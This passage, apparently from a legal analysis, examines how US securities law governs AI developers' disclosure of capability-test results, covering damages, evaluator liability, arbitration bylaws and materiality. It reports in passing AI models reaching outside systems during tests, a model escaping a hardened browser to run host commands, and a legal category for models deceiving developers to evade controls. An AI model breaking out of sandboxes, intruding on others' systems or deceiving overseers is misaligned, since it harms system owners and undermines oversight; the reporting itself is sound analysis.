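| Bought in the offering at $83 and still holds | $23 | $23, reduced to $8 | $8 |
| Bought at the opening price of $111.50 and still holds | $51.50 | The same, if the investor can trace | $8 |
| Bought at $111.50 and sold at the first-day close of $97.17 | $14.33 | Nothing, because the sale price was above $83 | Nothing, because the price was still inflated at the sale |
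| Bought an employee's share at $90 and still holds | $30 | Nothing, because the share was not part of the offering | $8 |

When the causes of the loss can be proved, most of these investors recover the same amount under either claim. The claims differ in who must prove those causes, which is the defendant under Section 11 and the investor under Rule 10b-5. If no expert can separate the effect of the test result from a general fall in AI shares that month, the buyer in the offering recovers the full $23 under Section 11 and nothing under Rule 10b-5. Such uncertainty is likely in a case about capability tests, because a worrying result at one developer may well move the shares of others.

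A fraud claim can also cover more people. MarketWatch calculated that about 2.75 billion Anthropic shares could be free to trade within 76 days. If all of them changed hands while the price was inflated, damages of $8 a share would total at most $22 billion. Plaintiffs would still have to prove intent or recklessness.

### Outside evaluators as experts

Developers regularly name outside testers in their system cards. Naming a tester in a registration statement can expose the tester to a lawsuit. Section 7 of the Securities Act covers accountants, engineers, appraisers and any other "person whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him". If the registration statement names such a person as having prepared or certified part of it, or a report for use in connection with it, the company must file that person's written consent. SEC Rule 436 also requires consent when the company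 quotes or summarizes a report or opinion in the registration statement and presents it as an expert's.

It is unsettled whether an AI evaluator is an expert in this sense. Evaluators have no licence and nothing like the standards that bind auditors. But the statute does not mention licences, and a company would write "METR found no dangerous capability" in its prospectus because METR's name carries weight with readers. The argument for requiring the evaluator's consent is strongest if the company commissioned the report for the offering, and weaker if the evaluator had published it months earlier for general readers.

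Under SEC staff guidance on valuation firms, a company needs a firm's consent if it attributes a figure to that firm, but not if it presents the figure as management's own and says that management considered an outside report. A developer might likewise avoid needing testers' consent by writing that it had judged a model's biological risk to be low after considering external tests. Investors would then learn that external tests existed but might not learn what the testers concluded.

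An evaluator has Section 11 liability as an expert only if it consents to being named as one. If it consents, it is liable for the passage attributed to it unless it can prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what it reported. The cap that protects underwriters does not apply to experts. If a faulty grading script had produced the error in the worked example, the evaluator could face a claim for billions, as large as the one against Anthropic. It might win with the due diligence defense, but only after years of legal fees.

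Directors and underwriters have the opposite interest, because they do not need to investigate a passage that rests on an expert's authority. They only have to show that they did not believe the passage was false and had no reasonable ground to believe so. An evaluator's consent would therefore give a board real protection while putting the evaluator at risk.

Credit rating agencies faced this choice in July 2010. An exemption in Rule 436 had allowed companies to print credit ratings in a prospectus without the agencies' consent. The Dodd-Frank Act, signed on 21 July, repealed it. The large agencies refused to consent because they did not want Section 11 liability for their ratings. But SEC rules required the prospectus for asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of loans, to disclose any rating that was a condition of the sale. Issuers could not meet that requirement without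 the agencies' consent, so new public offerings of these bonds stalled. On 22 July SEC staff told Ford Motor Credit, a large issuer of bonds backed by car loans, that they would not recommend enforcement if it omitted the ratings. The relief was to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely.

METR and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that tests models for deceptive behaviour, have at least as much reason to refuse as the agencies had. They are far smaller, so a claim that Moody's could survive might close them. But their refusal would not hold up the filing, because no SEC form requires an outside evaluator's findings. The company would put the passage in its own name or cut it, and the filing might show no sign of the refusal. In 2010, by contrast, the agencies' refusal blocked a market and forced the SEC staff to respond within a day.

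The Securities Act's definition of a person includes governments, so quoting a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute as an expert could require its consent, unless the SEC agreed that getting consent was impracticable. Suing the institute would be difficult, because foreign states have broad immunity in American courts, with exceptions that include commercial activity. Section 11 therefore poses less risk to the institute than to METR, but the institute may still refuse consent, because giving it would help a private company sell its shares.

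### Arbitration and the loss of the class action

A small investor who loses $23 on each of 100 shares has a claim worth $2,300, which is less than a lawyer would charge to read the prospectus. Class actions make such claims worth bringing by combining them. If a company can ban class actions, far fewer investors will sue, even though the damages formula is unchanged. A pension fund with ten million shares, at the same loss per share, would still have a $230 million claim and could afford to sue alone.

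For more than 30 years, the SEC opposed clauses that force shareholders into arbitration. It refused to declare at least two IPO registration statements effective until the companies removed such clauses, according to Paul Hastings' *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions in Governing Documents*. The SEC changed its position on 17 September 2025, by a vote of three to one, according to Weil's *The SEC's New Policy Statement Regarding Effectiveness Of Registration Statements* (2025). Under the new policy, an arbitration clause does not affect whether staff let a registration statement take effect, as long as the company discloses the clause adequately.

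The SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025) bases its reasoning on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The Supreme Court held in 1987 and 1989 that brokers could enforce arbitration agreements against customers with securities claims. In 2013 it enforced an arbitration agreement in an antitrust case even though arbitrating alone would have cost the plaintiff more than it could win. The SEC found nothing in the securities statutes that clearly overrides these precedents. It acknowledged that arbitration clauses could deter or prevent some investors from suing, and it took no view on whether the clauses are a good idea.

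The precedents may not fit perfectly, because a broker's customer signs a contract, while someone who buys a listed share signs nothing with the company and may never see its bylaws. The policy does not rule out this objection, since it states that the 1925 act applies only where there is a valid written agreement and that state law generally decides whether there is one.

SpaceX was the first major company to use the new policy in an IPO, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). Law professor Mohsen Manesh described how the company's bylaws work in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). They send every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if that court cannot hear it. Only federal courts can hear Exchange Act claims, which include all Rule 10b-5 claims,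 so those go to arbitration. Section 11 and Section 12 claims stay in the Texas court. The bylaws ban class actions in both court and arbitration, and the ban also protects the IPO's underwriters.

A SpaceX shareholder who objects to a false test result for an xAI model in the prospectus would therefore have to sue individually in Texas. If the result appeared only in a system card, the claim would eventually go to an arbitrator. Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* pointed out that the shareholder must first sue in the Business Court and obtain a final, unappealable judgment that the court lacks jurisdiction. If more than three similar claims arrive within three years, the later ones must wait for the outcome of the first, even though it does not bind them.

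The arrangement might not survive a challenge. Manesh considered the class-action ban weaker for Securities Act claims, because they stay in court, where the Federal Arbitration Act does not protect the ban. He also noted that SpaceX would give up class settlements, which end the claims of every member who does not opt out, and would have to resolve claims one at a time.

Three large public pension systems, two from New York and one from California, objected to the clause and other parts of SpaceX's governance before the IPO, according to IR Impact's *Shareholder advocacy group challenges SpaceX governance ahead of blockbuster $1.75 trn IPO* (2026). The clause does not bind the SEC, which can still sue SpaceX in federal court over the same statements.

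Many other companies have bylaws that limit where shareholders can sue, usually by requiring them to bring Securities Act claims in federal court. Delaware's highest court upheld these federal-forum clauses in *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020). The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) describes SpaceX's terms as far more restrictive, since a federal-forum clause still allows class actions and only changes which court hears them.

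There is no confirmation that Anthropic, a Delaware company, has adopted an arbitration clause, and Delaware law gives it a reason not to. The state's corporation statute, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *SEC Changes Staff Role in Processing Registration Statements Containing Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025), requires forum clauses to let stockholders bring their claims in "at least 1 court in this State" with jurisdiction over them. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* interpreted this as effectively ruling out mandatory arbitration, while the SEC wrote only that Delaware law "may prohibit" it. A Delaware company that wanted a clause like SpaceX's could argue that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides the state's rule, or it could first reincorporate in Texas, as SpaceX did.

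## When a test result must be disclosed

A listed American company can lawfully withhold information that would move its share price, because no federal statute or SEC rule requires it to disclose every material fact as it arises. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that silence "absent a duty to disclose" is not misleading under Rule 10b-5. A shareholder who complains that a developer withheld a worrying test result must therefore identify a rule that required the company to report it.

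European Union law, by contrast, requires listed companies to publish inside information as soon as possible, with limited grounds for delay. The closest American equivalent is in the stock exchanges' own rules. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, expects prompt disclosure of material information that would affect the price, but it enforces that rule itself, and courts have generally not let shareholders sue over a breach. An insider who knows of a material result, or a company that is buying back its own shares, must either disclose the result or not trade.

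### Where the duty comes from

Most of the specific duties are in Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the narrative parts of a filing. Item 105 requires a company to discuss the material factors that make investing in it speculative or risky and to explain how each affects the company. It discourages companies from listing generic risks that could apply to any business. In a February 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins recalled supporting the 2005 rule that extended risk factors to annual and quarterly reports. He had expected two or three pages on what worried management most. He said companies now file "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers".

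Item 105 requires companies to describe their risks, but not the evidence behind them. A developer whose policy could hold back its main product clearly has a risk to describe, but it can argue that it needn't include a test score. This argument gets weaker as the result gets more specific. Once testers have found that a particular model is close to a threshold, a general warning that models may someday need more safeguards no longer explains how the risk affects the company.

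Item 303, which governs management's discussion of results, requires a company to describe known trends or uncertainties that are "reasonably likely to have a material favorable or unfavorable impact" on its revenue or income. SEC guidance places "reasonably likely" between "remote" and "more likely than not". Unless management can conclude that an uncertainty is unlikely to materialise, it must assume the uncertainty will materialise and then decide whether the effect would be material. "Known" means known to management, so a test result that has reached the executives can trigger the disclosure requirement, while a capability that nobody has tested for usually can't.

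Two further rules require a company to add any material information needed to keep its required statements from being misleading. Rule 408 applies to registration statements, and Rule 12b-20 applies to periodic and current reports. Neither creates a general duty to disclose, because each depends on a statement the company was already required to make.

The Form 8-K item closest to a capability finding is Item 1.05, which requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The definition of an incident covers threats to the company's own systems and the information on them, such as theft of a model's weights. It probably would not cover a model breaking into someone else's network during a test, as Claude models did.

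A company that sells more shares faces a broader requirement. Form S-3, the short registration form for established companies, requires it to disclose any material changes in its affairs since the end of its last financial year that its reports have not already described. A developer could therefore withhold a result for two months and then have to disclose it to raise money.

### Silence after Macquarie

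Federal courts disagreed about whether investors could sue for fraud when a company simply left out something Item 303 required, until the U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary ran terminals that stored, among other products, No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5 percent from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its shares fell 41 percent.

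Moab Partners, an investor, argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to warn about the cap. The appeals court in New York agreed that a violation of Item 303 could support a Rule 10b-5 claim by itself. The Supreme Court unanimously vacated that decision and sent the case back. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits untrue statements and omissions that make "statements made" misleading, so a plaintiff who alleges an omission has to identify a statement it made misleading. A pure omission, in which the company says nothing and the silence carries no special meaning, does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required the company to speak.

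The Supreme Court contrasted this with Section 11, which covers a registration statement that leaves out a material fact "required to be stated therein". Suppose a developer's managers know that a test result will probably delay its main model, and Item 303 requires them to say so. If they leave it out of an S-1, buyers who can trace their shares to that registration statement can sue under Section 11 without proving intent. Shareholders have no Rule 10b-5(b) claim over the same omission from a quarterly report unless it made a statement in the report misleading. The SEC can enforce Item 303 in both cases. The Court did not decide whether the other two parts of Rule 10b-5, which deal with schemes and fraudulent practices, cover pure omissions.

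After *Macquarie*, a listed developer takes less private litigation risk by leaving its testing out of a quarterly report than by describing it in part. This creates an odd incentive, but companies seldom stay completely silent. If an AI developer writes anything about its safety process, release schedule or expected growth, omitting a test result could make those statements misleading.

### What makes a result material

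All these duties cover only material facts. The definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders should have learned before voting on a merger. A company has left out a material fact if there is a "substantial likelihood" that the fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder, because it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. The Court chose "would" over "might" because it feared that a lower standard would lead managers to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

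The total mix of information includes what the public already knows. Anthropic had published its four test incidents on its website weeks before it filed its S-1, so repeating them in the filing probably changed the mix very little. A developer that publishes a full system card on release day can likewise argue that omitting the results from a quarterly report changes little. Investors would answer that a sentence deep in a long technical document does not reach the market the way a plain warning would.

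A test result usually matters to investors because of what it could lead to. *Basic* dealt with this kind of uncertainty in merger talks, which may collapse at any time. The Court told judges to weigh an event's probability against its magnitude in light of the company's whole activity. It took this standard from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, a 1968 appeals court case that is about the closest analogy in securities law to a capability evaluation.

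In November 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled an exploratory hole in Ontario and pulled up a core unusually rich in copper and zinc. One core could not prove that a mine would be profitable, but the appeals court held that the result was material, and treated the insiders' rush to buy shares as evidence of its importance. The insiders broke the law by trading on the result before it was disclosed. The court accepted that the company itself could lawfully stay quiet at that stage because it had a good reason to, which was to buy the surrounding land first.

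A capability test also resembles the drill core in that a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. Ore in one hole shows that the site has ore, but an empty hole doesn't show that there is none nearby. Similarly, a model that fails a task in testing may still be capable of it. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability may therefore have a material result long before it has a firm one.

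In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a company's argument that reports of harm from its product could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70 percent of its sales, and doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. The Court reasoned that doctors and drug regulators often act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so investors may reasonably do so too. It added that the mere existence of a few bad reports isn't enough, and that courts have to look at their source, content and context.

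This matters for biological uplift trials, which tend to be small. In a hypothetical trial, 9 of 20 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and 5 of another 20 complete it without. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. A developer might still add safeguards or postpone a release because of it. After *Matrixx*, the developer could not defend its silence to investors only by saying that the result was not statistically significant, and its decision to act on the result would count against it.

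### Working out a three-month delay

Suppose a test result creates a 15 percent chance that a developer will hold back a model for three months, and that the model brings in 30 percent of annual revenue. If sales come evenly through the year and customers buy nothing else in the meantime, the expected loss is

0.15 × 0.30 × 3/12 ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percent of annual revenue. Accountants often treat anything below 5 percent as presumptively immaterial, and by that measure the developer could leave the result out.

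The rule of thumb gives a different answer if the developer assumes the delay will occur, because the loss is then 7.5 percent of revenue, which is above the threshold. A fixed percentage works poorly when the result changes this way with the assumptions. *Basic* calls for courts to balance probability and magnitude, but the Court never told judges to multiply the two and compare the product with a fixed percentage.

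| Chance of a three-month hold | Model's share of revenue | Revenue lost if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| 67% | 30% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| 15% | 80% | 20% | 3.0% |
| 15% | 3% | 0.75% | 0.1% |

If the developer applied the 5 percent line to the expected loss, it could stay silent until the hold was about two-thirds likely, which few investors would accept. By contrast, a company like Alphabet, for which one model might account for a small share of revenue, could have a good argument that the same score is immaterial.

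In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), SEC staff allowed the 5 percent figure as a first step but required qualitative factors to be considered as well. These include whether an error hides a change in a trend, conceals a failure to meet analysts' expectations, turns a loss into a profit, concerns an important part of the business, or affects compliance with regulation. The bulletin is about mistakes in financial statements, but courts have applied its factors to omissions elsewhere in a filing.

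Several of them point towards disclosure in the example. The model is a flagship product, analysts follow its release date, and a developer may have little profit to cover the losses from a delay. If the company has $40 billion in annual revenue and a 2 percent profit margin, it earns $800 million a year. A three-month hold that loses $3 billion in sales but saves $1 billion in computing and other costs would reduce profit by $2 billion, leaving a loss of $1.2 billion for the year. The loss could be smaller if customers wait and buy later, or larger if they move to a rival and stay there.

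The closest precedent is *Litwin v. Blackstone* (2011). Investors in the private equity firm's IPO said it had failed to disclose trouble at two companies it had invested in. Blackstone answered that each investment fell below the 5 percent threshold. The federal appeals court in New York let the Section 11 case go ahead, partly because the investments belonged to the firm's flagship business. The court also rejected the argument that the wider market trends were public knowledge, because investors did not know how much those trends would hurt Blackstone. The firm settled in 2013 for $85 million. An AI developer that argues investors already know about safety delays would face the same objection.

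On these figures the result is probably material, but that doesn't automatically create a duty to disclose it. A 15 percent chance may not be "reasonably likely" under Item 303, since the SEC has never set a numerical threshold for that phrase. Item 105 fits better because it covers risk factors, which can describe events that probably won't happen. A lawyer drafting the filing would most likely add a sentence there that might well omit both the score and the 15 percent estimate.

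### Astra as a test case

These facts can develop over a few weeks, as they did with OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in the model, and it paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

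On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) upgraded the finding, concluding after further tests that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

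OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over the previous several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It planned to release the model soon, but to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. The test result does not account for every delay in that period, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its other models broke into Hugging Face, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. Neither post gave a probability, revenue share or length of delay that an investor could use to repeat the calculation above.

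If OpenAI had been a large, established listed company, its report for the quarter to 30 June would have been due on Monday 10 August, three days after the first announcement. Its lawyers would have had to consider the finding under Items 105 and 303 over a weekend. If the evaluations had finished a few days later, the next compulsory report would have come in November. By then the company might have described the episode as over, since it already considered its safeguards good enough for release on 1 September.

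### Harm to people who own no shares

Materiality measures importance to investors, but most of the harm that dangerous capability evaluations look for would fall on other people. Limited liability widens this gap by capping shareholders' losses at the value of their shares. If a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm to the public is $1 billion. Shareholders can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is $100 million, which is a tenth of the expected harm and 0.1 percent of the company's value.

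A court might still find such a risk material, because courts consider magnitude under *Basic*, and shareholders would lose their entire investment if the company were destroyed. But the filing would only need to describe the danger to the company.

Chakravorti's second prospectus, a "Public Risk Statement", is meant to cover the rest. Chakravorti maintains a 103-entry register of AI harms, compiled with Oxfam, and compared Anthropic's prospectus against it. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. The proposed statement would report who checks an AI system's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of others. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the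 people its conduct affects. Chakravorti sees the new document as a way for Anthropic to live up to its charter.

The proposal would do more for everyday harms than for dangerous capabilities. Investigators can document its examples after the fact, including people wrongly flagged by a Dutch fraud algorithm and a Polish doctor whose skills eroded. A capability evaluation concerns a catastrophe that has not happened, so a register of past harms would not cover it. Delaware also requires the benefit report only every two years and addresses it to stockholders, who alone can sue if the company neglects its balancing duty. A public statement would add little to the Risk Reports Anthropic already publishes unless a regulator or a right to sue backed it.

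### Publication laws outside securities regulation

California, New York and the European Union have laws requiring developers to report on safety whether or not an investor would care. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the binding AI Act.

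| | Reports on a new model | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Public report at or before release, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
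| EU Code of Practice | Report to the EU's AI Office before release; a public summary where needed to assess or reduce risks | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the AI Act, the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

The Code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A developer acting in good faith can send the full model report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. Both American laws also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. In California, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

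These laws come closer than Regulation S-K to requiring disclosure of actual test results, but publication is due when a model is released, not when a capability is discovered. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have waited until Astra's launch to tell the public what it found in August. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Those summaries are confidential, so the agency may know more about an unreleased model than investors do.

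The incident rules have gaps too. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic's four incidents, which apparently did no lasting harm, would be hard to fit into any of these categories. They fit better in the EU's category for serious cybersecurity breaches.

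The penalties are small next to securities damages. A $1 million fine is less than a thousandth of the $7.8 billion cap in the Section 11 example, even after losses from other causes are subtracted. SB 53 may matter more to shareholders because of the information it makes public. A report published under the law becomes part of the total mix of information, and anyone can compare it with the company's next securities filing.

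### What the SEC is changing

The SEC has no rule about AI disclosures, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, does not want one. On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which can't make rules, voted to recommend guidance that would have companies define AI, explain how their boards oversee it and report material uses. The committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in current filings, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) excerpts the committee's draft, which would have added these disclosures to existing items of Regulation S-K, including Item 303. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reported that Atkins rejected the idea the same day because existing rules already cover AI when it is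 material. Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* quotes him as saying that "investors can rely on our current principles-based rules".

Even if the SEC had accepted the recommendation, it would have led to little disclosure of capability test results. It mainly covered companies that deploy AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, which would have no biological weapons test results to report.

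In January 2026 Atkins ordered a review of all of Regulation S-K, announced in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). The statement cited *TSC* and its warning about an avalanche of information. National Law Review's *SEC Launches Comprehensive Review to Reform Regulation S-K* (2026) described the aim as leaner disclosure centred on materiality. In the February speech, Atkins suggested two ways to shorten risk factors. The SEC or the company could publish a standard list of risks common to most businesses, separate from the annual report, or the SEC could protect companies from liability for omitting the effects of well-publicised events likely to affect most companies.

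Either change could improve what investors learn about AI developers. A general warning that criminals may misuse AI could move to the standard list, leaving more room in the filing for findings about particular models. The liability protection would need careful drafting, because a large cyberattack using an AI model might be a publicised event that affects most companies but would also be a very specific risk for that model's developer.

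The general proposal is late. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) listed a "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices" for October, but by early December the SEC had issued only the part on executive pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), which came out on 13 November. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) pointed out that existing requirements stay in force in the meantime.

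Another SEC proposal, from May 2026, could affect the disclosure of test results more. It would let companies replace their three quarterly reports with a half-year report on a new Form 10-S, due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends. The form would still cover material changes to risk factors, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. But a company that chose this schedule would not file a November report, so a result like Astra's that arrived just after the August deadline would not have to appear in a periodic report until the annual report, due around 1 March.

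The SEC's enforcement staff are reading what AI companies file. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reported that their director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October that the main concern was "accurate disclosures about material information". Reuters named no company under review. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* described the target as companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, which is a different subject from what a model can do.

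President Trump said in late November that the SEC plans to make the term "super intelligence" mandatory (Bramwell, 2026, *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of 'Super Intelligence' Term*). If the SEC did so, developers would have to decide how to use the term in filings about models that their own safety reports describe as falling short of superintelligence.

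## When a statement about testing is misleading

*Macquarie* protects a developer that stays silent about its tests, but not one that tells investors a half-truth, an accurate statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The Supreme Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert.

A company that mentions a subject doesn't have to tell investors everything about it. An omission is misleading only if it leaves them with a materially wrong idea of how things stand, and judges often disagree about when it does. Many of the leading rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, including California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta have their headquarters. Most of these rulings decided only whether to dismiss a suit before trial. At that stage judges assume that the investors' factual allegations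 are true, so a ruling for the investors lets the case continue without deciding whether there was fraud.

### Risks that had already happened

In the spring of 2018, Google found that a bug in Google+, its social network, had for three years let outside developers collect profile data that users had marked private. Google kept only two weeks of the relevant logs, so it could not tell who had misused the data and could only estimate that the bug had exposed hundreds of thousands of people. Its legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would probably trigger "immediate regulatory interest" and almost guarantee that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would have to testify before Congress.

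Google's parent, Alphabet, filed quarterly reports that April and July without mentioning the bug. In both, it referred investors to the risk factors in its last annual report, where it had warned that privacy concerns "could" damage its reputation and results, and said there had been "no material changes" to them. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug on 8 October, and Alphabet's share price fell by about $76 over three days.

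Rhode Island, which had invested public employees' pension money in Alphabet shares, sued the company. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) that a warning about what "could" or "may" happen can mislead investors when the company knows that it already has. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the software bug at issue before filing the reports. The judges replied that Google's business depended on trust, which a software fix would not restore, and that an internal memo had described other security weaknesses. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

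The sentence about "no material changes" mattered a great deal. Alphabet's head of investor relations had referred callers to the same risk factors on two earnings calls without saying that nothing had changed, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the claim over those remarks. It also dismissed a claim about the chair Google left empty at a Senate hearing, because failing to appear is not a statement.

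The Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Facebook Securities Litigation* (2023). Facebook had warned in its February 2017 annual report that improper access to user data "could" harm its business and reputation. By then it had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on over thirty million users through a personality quiz. Two of the three judges found the warning misleading because the improper access had already happened, even if Facebook did not yet know whether its reputation had suffered.

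Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented on this point. He read the warning as a statement about future harm to the business, not about whether anyone had already misused the data. He thought Alphabet's case was different because Alphabet had a memo predicting the harm and had told investors that nothing had changed. The federal appeals court for Ohio and nearby states took a similar view in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), an unpublished decision about the owner of KFC. Chicken from a Chinese supplier had failed tests for drug residues, and Yum's filings warned only that food safety problems could hurt sales. The court thought that a warning about future harm would not generally mislead investors about the present.

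Bumatay's reading fits the literal words better, but investors also take a warning as a sign of what the company has and hasn't seen. Facebook's own lawyer partly accepted this at the Supreme Court, agreeing that a risk disclosure can mislead through "an embedded premise" about the current state of affairs (Rev, *Facebook and Cambridge Analytica Hearing*). The justices heard argument on 6 November 2024 but never settled the question. They dismissed the appeal sixteen days later in a one-line order, which left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place (Coyne, *Georgetown Law Journal*).

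After the case returned to the trial court, the judge in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (N.D. Cal. 2026) let the risk-factor claims about the original misuse of the data continue. Facebook had argued that nobody would try to deceive the market through risk factors buried in a long filing drafted by lawyers. The judge answered that the purpose of such filings is to inform the market. Facebook also pointed to press reports about Cambridge Analytica published before the annual report, but most of them mentioned the data collection only in passing, and Facebook had said only that it was investigating.

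Anthropic avoided this problem in its prospectus by disclosing that four models had reached outside systems during tests. A warning that models "could" do so would have closely resembled Alphabet's. The same problem could arise with each new filing. If a fifth model reached an outside system next spring and Anthropic's next quarterly report stated that its risk factors had not materially changed, investors could make almost the same claim as in *Alphabet*.

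After the *Alphabet* ruling, Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* suggested that companies add a disclaimer saying that describing a risk does not mean it hasn't already happened. This may help a little. Facebook disclosed that hacking and malware had "occurred on our systems in the past", but the majority gave it no credit for this disclosure because the Cambridge Analytica misuse was a different kind of event. Tesla did better in *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), a suit over its production targets. It had told investors that it had already run into the kind of difficulty it was warning about.

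### Good results without the bad ones

Arena Pharmaceuticals was developing a weight-loss drug called lorcaserin. By February 2007, early results from a rat study indicated that the drug was causing breast, brain, skin and nerve tumors. Arena believed that the hormone prolactin explained the tumors and that humans were not at risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let human trials continue but asked for follow-up studies and regular updates. Investors did not know about the rat results, Arena's explanation or the FDA's requests.

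In March 2009 Arena's chief executive, Jack Lief, told investors that he was confident of approval, and listed "all the animal studies that have been completed" among his reasons. The FDA published its concerns about the rat study in September 2010, and Arena's shares fell 40 percent in a day. A trial judge dismissed the investors' suit, reasoning that Arena and the FDA had disagreed in good faith about the science. The Ninth Circuit's *Schueneman v. Arena Pharm., Inc* (2016) reversed that decision. The court's summary in Justia's *Schwartz v. Arena Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2016) explains that Arena had to disclose the rat study once it cited animal studies as support. The law firm Orrick's *Ninth Circuit Smells a Rat and Reinstates Claim* warned drug companies that this holds even when they reasonably believe that the regulator's concerns are unfounded.

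The FDA approved lorcaserin in 2012. In 2020 it asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug, because a large trial had found more cancer among patients who took it. The legal analysis depends on what Arena knew and said in 2009, so neither decision changes it. Likewise, a developer that honestly thinks an alarming test result is a fluke may turn out to be right, but it still can't cite its other tests and leave that one out.

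The FDA had required Orexigen to check whether its weight-loss drug, Contrave, raised the risk of heart attacks and similar events. After a quarter of the planned number of events, patients on Contrave had suffered 41 percent fewer than those on a placebo. The FDA told Orexigen's executives that this early figure had "a high degree of uncertainty" and was likely to change. Orexigen disclosed the figure in an 8-K in March 2015, calling the analysis preliminary and noting that it might not predict future results. Its shares rose from $5.79 to as much as $9.37.

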